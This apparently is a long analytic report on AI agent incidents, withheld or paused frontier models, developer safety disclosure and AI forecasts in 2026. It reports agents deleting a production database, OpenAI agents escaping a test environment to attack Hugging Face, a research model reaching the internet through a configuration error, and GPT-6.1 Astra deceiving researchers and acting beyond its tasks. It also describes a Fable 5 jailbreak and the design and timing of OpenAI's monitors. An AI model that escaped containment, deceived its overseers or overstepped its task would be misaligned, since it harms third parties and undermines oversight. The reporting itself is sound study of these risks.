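Tom's Hardware reported that Railway restored PocketOS's files, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. However, the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". A damage total based on early reports would therefore overstate the loss in this case.

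Most public information about the cause comes from Crane, though the recovery confirms that the deletion happened. Crane's post also highlights a written confession from the agent, but this is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain an error will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

Similar accidents have followed. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports one in which an agent seems to have mishandled links between folders. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products meant to prevent such damage, but the bigger problem is that nobody knows how many jobs agents did without incident. The accident rate would be about one in 5,300 if agents did a million jobs, and one in 5.3 million if they did a billion. Companies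 also have good reasons to keep quiet about accidents, so the true number is surely higher than 188.

Laboratory tests such as Anthropic's weakened sandbox measure how often an agent misbehaves, but only in situations that testers designed to tempt it. Unlike those tests, the PocketOS incident involved a real combination of a carelessly handled token, a permissive cloud service and badly placed backups.

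### What developers publish about their agents

A business that wants to know about such risks before installing an agent depends largely on the developer's documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what was public about 30 agents at the end of 2025.

The researchers started with 95 candidate agents, which they found with the help of language models. To qualify, an agent had to work towards a general goal with little supervision, make at least three tool calls by itself, be able to change things on a computer and handle varied tasks. It also had to be open to the public and usable without programming skills. Either the agent or its developer had to be prominent, for example through 10,000 web searches or a company value of $1 billion.

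The team filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all, from public documents and demonstrations, without testing the agents themselves. Seven researchers each handled certain kinds of field for every agent, and a second person reviewed each entry. Researcher and reviewer disagreed on only 37 entries. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

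Twenty-four of the 30 agents were released or received major agent features in 2024 or 2025. The index rates autonomy from Level 1, where the user directs the work, to Level 5, where the user only observes.

| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | Levels 1 to 3 | 44% |
| Browser | 5 | Levels 4 to 5 | 60% |
| Enterprise | 13 | Levels 1 to 2 during setup, often 3 to 5 once running | 66% |

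Enterprise agents are the easiest to misjudge, because an employee has plenty of control while setting one up step by step, but afterwards an incoming email or a database change can start it with nobody present. Chat agents usually keep the user most involved and are also the best documented.

Only four of the 30 agents had their own safety document: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For the rest, a buyer could at best consult the documentation for the underlying model, usually a version of GPT, Claude or Gemini. That is a poor substitute because models that refuse a request in chat may carry it out with tools, and because scaffolds and permissions differ between products. Nine developers published capability scores for their agents, often without matching safety results.

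An empty field means the researchers found no public information. The developer may have run tests and kept the results private, or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin. The index therefore measures disclosure, so a well-documented agent isn't necessarily safe.

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* of February 2025, also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about their safety. Comparing the two editions doesn't show whether disclosure improved, because Staufer and colleagues changed the entry criteria and the fields. They also covered fewer systems in greater depth. The first edition included more agents from university groups, and those groups answered the researchers' questions more readily than companies did.

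## Case reports: models withheld, restricted or delayed

Models that developers hold back are usually compared with GPT-2. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters but at first released only a 124-million-parameter version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

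OpenAI staged GPT-2's release by size because it had no other way to control how people used it. Anyone who downloaded the model could run it unfiltered and unobserved. OpenAI held it back because it lacked safeguards, even though it was tiny by today's standards. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but the delay may have prevented some, or the danger may have been small all along, so it's unclear whether the delay was worthwhile. Two computer science graduates had published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy in August, so the last three months of waiting can't have achieved much.

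By 2026 the leading American companies ran their models on their own servers, which let them release a model and still control its use. The models could also act as agents, which gave the companies and the US government new reasons to limit their release.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026. Working as an agent, the model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write attacks that exploited them. Anthropic reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model to organisations that maintain such software so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

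Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking ability. It had no safeguard it trusted to tell defenders from attackers, so it chose who could use the model instead of filtering their requests. Nobody can say how many attacks this prevented, because there was no general release to compare it with. The head start it gave defenders may also have been short. By early July, the Chinese security company 360 had announced a tool that it claimed matched Mythos's cyber abilities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

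On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers meant to block dangerous cyber requests. Vetted organisations got Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control order from the US government. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't separate citizens from non-citizens among its users, so it switched both models off for everyone. In a guide for clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies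 to consider whether they need to check nationality.

The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. The Center for AI Safety says Amazon reportedly prompted the order by discovering a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for software flaws despite safeguards meant to prevent this.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. It expected someone to find one eventually, so it also monitored traffic and kept customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough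 to recall a model, no company could release a new model.

The last argument is strong, because the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested up to late 2025, and a narrow one is easier to find. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less convincing. It shows that the demonstration was harmless, but a technique that gets Fable 5 to look for easy flaws might also work for difficult ones that GPT-5.5 would miss. A tester could settle this by trying the jailbreak on code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic's statement doesn't report such a test. It says only that nothing disclosed to the company had given an attacker any help specific to Mythos.

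The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had added a classifier to block the reported technique. According to the Center for AI Safety, which cites a letter by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity.

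The model's parameters and abilities apparently didn't change, so its availability depended on its safeguards, or at least on the government's confidence in them. The repair doesn't prove that the original jailbreak was dangerous. The government may have judged the new classifier necessary, or it may have accepted Anthropic's explanation and wanted a visible fix before backing down. Outsiders can't tell which without the government's technical assessment.

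In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It also called for a shared industry framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks. This would help in cases like this one, where the two sides disagreed much more about how severe the jailbreak was than about whether it existed.

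### The GPT-5.6 preview

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The government had asked for this, reportedly because of similar cybersecurity concerns. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access.

OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process the default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including network defenders. The preview caused less disruption than the Fable 5 order because no customer lost a model they already depended on. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 more widely. In a 1 September news story, Seetharaman describes the largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the company's most advanced public model.

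The model seems to have been delayed because of its hacking ability. The case provides little evidence about its safeguards, because the government made its request before the public could attack them. Twenty trusted partners can test whether a model is useful and find some of its faults, but they are a poor substitute for thousands of strangers trying to misuse it. An uneventful preview would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguards work.

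### OpenAI's pauses

An attack by OpenAI's own agents caused the next delays. In July 2026, OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model took part. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week later.

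A chain of pauses and delays followed.

| Dates in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | Reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack | Resumed under stricter controls |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Security, and too little evidence of good behaviour | Restarted |
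| August to 3 September | Astra, its next model | Hacking ability | Released as GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | Resumed |
| From 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | It fell short of safety standards | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

Refusal training and account bans would have been irrelevant, because no user had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in later tests, the safeguards on the company's public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the controls on customers' use of the model were tighter than those on use by OpenAI's own researchers.

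OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the gap arose because the company had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The monitoring didn't cover every evaluation in which a model had tools. The new rules required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol.

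The new monitor works in stages, much like the classifiers on public chatbots. Detectors read the model's internal activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to either confirm a false alarm or pause the work. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the first flag. That would have been much better than a week, but it is still a long time for a model that can hack.

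Monitoring also requires a lot of computing. OpenAI estimated the overhead at about 20% of the computing being monitored. Anthropic's 2026 probe-based classifiers for chatbots add less than 1%, but their task is much easier because they only need to detect a narrow set of forbidden subjects, while OpenAI's monitor has to classify whether a long series of actions amounts to a break-in.

#### Astra's hacking ability

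While this was going on, OpenAI's tests of Astra produced a second reason for delay. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy. A model gets this rating if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them, without human help.
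- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risk. OpenAI voluntarily informed the White House.

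By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Besides breaking into a web browser, the model had combined several unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. The rating determined which safeguards the model needed, and OpenAI released it two days later after judging the new ones good enough. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work.

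Two of OpenAI's results support that judgement. On its set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran a test that imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack. It gave each model the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, some of them impossible, and left a tempting way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

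The second result may not be decisive, because OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already knew about, at a time when it was also training its models to respect security restrictions. A model can do well in such a test and still misbehave in a situation its developer hasn't imagined. On 20 September, less than three weeks after OpenAI published the result, its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The incident doesn't contradict Astra's score, since it involved a different kind of opportunity to misbehave and OpenAI didn't name the model, but it is a good reason not to relax containment on the basis of a zero in a test.

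This second incident also went much better than the first. The monitors OpenAI had spent August building detected the escape, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. This is some evidence that the monitors worked, but it doesn't show how many other escapes went unnoticed.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected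 it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

This is the clearest case here of a model's own conduct as an agent stopping its release. The model's main selling point was its ability to work alone, which also made its faults more serious, because a user who leaves an agent unattended won't notice when it goes beyond the task. A classifier for weapons or hacking requests would have done little about either fault.

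OpenAI gave up a product weeks before launch, which is credible evidence that its internal tests can change a decision. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 was worse than models already on sale or had only failed to meet a standard that OpenAI had raised over the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol, which tried to break in so often in the imitation of the Hugging Face attack, was a public product at the time. OpenAI's production safeguards would have constrained it, but its release, compared with GPT-6.1's cancellation, suggests that the standard had risen.

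The delay lasted until November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Both that model and GPT-6.2 Sol are rated Critical for cybersecurity. The rating had slowed development in August, but within about three months OpenAI had an established way of handling it.

#### The November rules

OpenAI had already argued for more formal reviews on the day it confirmed the shelving. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case of the sort the aviation and nuclear industries use, a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI because each new level of ability brings surprises.

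OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, turns some of this into rules for three stages: research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises each stage. Research models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's own models repeatedly try to escape so that staff can find gaps first. If a research model still reaches the internet, the system automatically pauses its work and alerts security staff. Before employees can use a model with the internet and company systems, OpenAI tests how it behaves and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Outside parties test the most capable models before public release.

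A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also stops the output if Control Room itself fails, which is the right default because an agent could otherwise escape control by disabling it. The total delay also includes the time it takes a person or system to detect the problem. Even without that time, a 35-second delay would be too long to stop an agent like the Cursor one that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

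OpenAI does not claim that its test environments are impossible to breach. On the day OpenAI published the rules, EconoTimes also reported that California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards. These are allegations, and the count could mix trivial escapes with serious ones. But if the number is even roughly right, escapes were common and the Hugging Face attack was an unusually harmful one.

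Under the rules, OpenAI decides through its own reviews whether a model moves on, and an internal advisory group handles staff disagreements about disclosing an incident. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra under this arrangement. It hasn't yet had to apply the rules when waiting would mean losing a great deal while a competitor released an equally capable model.

### Anthropic's delays in November

At the start of September, Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had also had trouble with agents during the summer. They noted that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety rules.

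The larger decision, announced on 30 November, was to delay pretraining Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) described this and other measures Anthropic had taken on its own in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argued that companies should slow down enough to build AI safely, though not stop. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main reasons for the delay, which were to improve the security of the model's parameters and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Amodei wrote that no actual or suspected incident had led to the delay. Anthropic could extend it if still dissatisfied in January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

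Security matters at this stage because a thief who copied the parameters could use the model as freely as an open-weight one.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as ensuring that safety and security measures keep up with development. The pause resembles the Mythos Preview decision but is a standing policy. Anthropic can build a model, and perhaps give selected users access, before it trusts the model's safeguards enough to sell it to everyone.

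Weak filters delayed public release, while concern about theft and alignment delayed pretraining. The pretraining delay is the only case in this section in which a developer postponed building a new base model, so it is the most directly connected to scale.

#### What six weeks buys

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a competitor, the delay would use up almost half of its lead.

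Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has a model of how AI speeds up AI research. Its median estimate is only two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Anthropic makes up most of the delay because research continues in the meantime. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year (an invented rate), they would cut it by about 12% over six weeks. A training run that would have taken 100 days if started in November would take 88 if started in January, so Anthropic would recover 12 of the 42 lost days from this effect alone. It can also keep improving its existing models and using them for research.

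In a measure that could matter more, Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on capabilities.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

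These are Lifland's medians, and they assume the waits continue for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. A wait has a larger effect than a single postponed run because it applies to every new model, and each delayed model would have helped build the next.

Lifland stresses that these forecasts are very uncertain. They depend on how much today's models already speed up research, which is hard to measure. The basic comparison is more reliable than the exact numbers, because a company that postpones one step while continuing the others loses less time than the length of the postponement. Lifland would prefer a pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, and so has a reason to stress how little six weeks achieves, while Amodei has the opposite incentive.

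The delay could be useful even if it didn't postpone dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its parameters harder to steal, the next model will be better protected from theft. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Lifland's figure of two to three days doesn't measure either benefit.

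It is harder to judge how much Anthropic gave up. It announced the delay 11 days after its stock market debut, which raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Having just sold shares, the company had good reasons both to avoid unnecessary delays and to look responsible. Outsiders don't know whether the training run would otherwise have been ready to start in November. Extending the delay in January, if progress on safety is poor, would be better evidence of a real sacrifice.

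Amodei also proposed giving the government power to block commercial releases and internal training of models that pose an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined process. Such a process would have met Anthropic's objection to the procedure in June. Lifland supports such a power but doubts that any process could avoid contested judgements, because nobody can assess these risks well. The Fable 5 dispute supports that view. A clearer process would have required the government to give its reasons, but competent experts could still have disagreed about the jailbreak.

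### Kimi K3 and open release

On 17 July, about two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, and released its parameters the same month. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Vals AI, a testing company, ranked Kimi K3 second overall, behind Fable 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

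None of the controls in the earlier cases would work on a downloaded copy of K3. Moonshot can't suspend an account, switch the model off, or add a classifier after learning of a jailbreak, as Anthropic did in June. A US order to a company that runs its own servers can take effect within hours, but no government can recall a file from thousands of private computers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the same reason for postponing an open-weight model in 2025, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," as AINews reported.

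That permanence also has advantages. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, every customer, including those who used it to defend networks, lost the model without warning. A hospital or security team with its own copy of K3 doesn't face that risk. It can also add its own filters and keep sensitive data on its own machines.

K3's size is now the main obstacle to unsupervised use. It is a fairly low one, since an organised criminal group could afford to run the model, though a curious teenager could not. At four bits per parameter, K3's parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. Ten 141-gigabyte Nvidia H200 chips could just hold them, and two servers with eight chips each would leave room for the agent's context. At Erdil's price of $3 per chip per hour, the two servers would cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would probably cost over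 $14,000, which is enough to run K3 for about 12 days. Removing K3's trained refusals would cost extra, because training needs more memory than running a model.

K3 also weakens the case for some restrictions on closed models. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the flaws in the June demonstration, K3 could probably find them too, since Artificial Analysis rated the two models' performance as comparable. Blocking Fable 5 again for the same reason would then achieve little. Withholding an ability that K3 lacks could still make sense.

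It is uncertain how many such abilities there are. K3's published results mostly concern coding, office work and interface design, and don't establish that it can find and exploit unknown flaws as Mythos can. Moonshot also compared K3 with Fable 5 "with fallback", meaning that the weaker Opus 4.8 would have answered any question that set off Fable 5's classifiers. This probably made little difference on the engineering task in question, but it would matter a great deal in a test of hacking skills, so a fair test of those would compare K3 with Mythos 5.

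K3 was released despite its size, its hacking ability and the lack of enforceable safeguards. Whether that was a mistake depends on what people have done with it, and there is no good way to find out. Private copies leave no logs, so an absence of reported attacks is weak evidence of safety. Investigators might connect an attack to K3 if they seized the attacker's machines, but they would still have to determine whether another model would have worked just as well.

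## Forecasts and surveys: what was predicted and what happened

A forecast needs a date and a measurable outcome before anyone can score it, and forecasts about agents usually have both. Forecasts about model size are harder to check because companies stopped publishing parameter counts. Very few people have made testable forecasts about safeguards.

### Model size

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry was "at the end of the era" of giant models and would improve models in other ways. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, reports that Altman cared about capability rather than parameter count, and was happy to get it from smaller models or from several working together. Meyer also mentions a likely motive, the reported $100 million cost of training GPT-4.

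Altman's forecast that the era of giant models was ending held for about two years. GPT-4o was probably much smaller than GPT-4, and most of the progress up to o3 seems to have come from reasoning and reinforcement learning. But OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest chat model in February 2025, and the best current estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters. The 90% band for that estimate is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, mostly above the 1.8 trillion usually given for GPT-4. Giant models probably came back, but Altman's forecast can't be tested conclusively because he named no size or date.

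In December 2024, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. He expected these models in the first half of 2025 and thought they would match or slightly exceed GPT-4's size.

Whether Erdil was right depends on how large GPT-4 was. GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 scored about the same as GPT-4 or slightly higher on Li's factual-recall test, which would make them about 0.9 to 1.6 times its size, much as Erdil expected. But Li's estimate for GPT-5.4 is 1.1 trillion parameters, well below GPT-4's size if the usual figure of 1.8 trillion is correct. Each of Li's estimates could easily be off by a factor of three. Erdil's timing seems less accurate, since o3, released in April 2025, was apparently still based on GPT-4o.

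He also gave a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation's release. The outcome won't be known until about 2028. If size grows with the square root of training compute, and compute keeps growing 5× a year, models would grow about 11-fold in three years (5^1.5), so odds close to even still seem reasonable.

Erdil guessed that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters would suit most customers better than a 100-trillion-parameter one, and that has held up so far. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and the central estimates for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 are 3.5 and 4.7 trillion. No company is known to sell a model near 100 trillion, so nobody has tested the comparison directly.

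### METR's trend line

METR's original trend, from March 2025, showed time horizons doubling every seven months. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports the resulting forecast that models would be able to do month-long tasks sometime between 2027 and 2031. Starting from one hour in March 2025, that rate implies a horizon of about 7 hours by November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours.

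METR had warned that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only six data points supported the faster rate. Doubling every five months would have given a time horizon of 16 hours by November 2026, and doubling every three months about 100 hours, so the actual figure falls within the range. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets, but growth hadn't slowed by November 2026.

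In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. The November figure is far closer to her first forecast. But METR obtained it on new, harder tasks, while Cotra's revised guess was about tasks like the old ones, on which the same models might well have a longer horizon.

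### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027. It included many numbers so that its writers could check it later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of those writers, found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that figure to 75%.

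Individual results varied widely around the average. In the scenario, agents fixed 85% of the software faults in a checked version of SWE-bench by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

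The authors' expectations moved back and then forward again:

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Full coding automation to superintelligence | During 2027, in the scenario |
| Early 2026 | Full coding automation | 2029 (Kokotajlo's median); early 2030s (Lifland's) |
| April 2026 | Full coding automation | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human researchers | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
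| November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human researchers | Likely during 2027 (all the authors) |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one year.

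The November change came instead from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

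Either the forecasters' model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and outsiders have little way to tell which. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence is therefore a weak basis for moving a forecast by a year or more, even if the estimate turns out to be right. The new forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

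### Todd's scoring

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

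| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
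| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a median 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

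Todd attributes some of the errors to caution about the trend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it goes from 10% to 20% in one interval, but a forecaster who has seen it rise from 2% to 4% may expect another two-point gain, to 12%.

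Todd's questions lean towards mathematics, programming and revenue, where progress was fastest. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict him because it selects the loudest predictions and grades them against their deadlines. Only one of the five claims it had settled by August came true. The misses include claims that AI would write 90% of code and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, though it would be a fairly good forecast by Todd's standard.

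Forecasters were also overconfident. Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% confidence ranges on 30 questions about AI. On one question about how well an AI system would do in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could have fallen within more than half of them.

### Extending the trend by a year

If a horizon of 27 hours doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

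27 × 2^(t/d) hours

The table applies this from November 2026, using METR's latest doubling time, the 4.2 months implied by its first and last figures, and the original seven months.

| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2027 | In 40-hour weeks | Reaches a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | About 270 hours | Nearly 7 | September 2027 |
| 4.2 months | About 196 hours | 5 | October 2027 |
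| 7 months | About 89 hours | 2 | Mid-2028 |

Even if the true starting horizon is half of 27 hours, every date moves later by only one doubling time. All these figures are for a 50% success rate on tasks with checkable answers, and agents do worse on real office work.

The trend could slow for several reasons. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect training compute and research staff to grow more slowly. As Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning is also harder to use on work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction, and longer projects probably contain more of that work. Developers may also choose to pause, although Lifland expects Anthropic's six-week training delay to set progress back by only a few days.

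It could also speed up, because better AI makes AI research faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) includes a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation relies on one uncertain estimate from one company and assumes the feedback continues, so it deserves much less weight than the table.

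Cotra's earlier post gives another reason for a sudden jump. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but people routinely split a month-long project into smaller jobs. Agents that can reliably do 80-hour jobs might therefore complete projects of almost any length, with some agents assigning work to others. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

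Time horizons may become too long to measure while the trend still holds. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and testing a 270-hour horizon would require tasks that take a person months. It is also unclear what a given horizon would mean in practice. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to an AI that could replace a company's programmers, and now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

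### Predictions about safeguards

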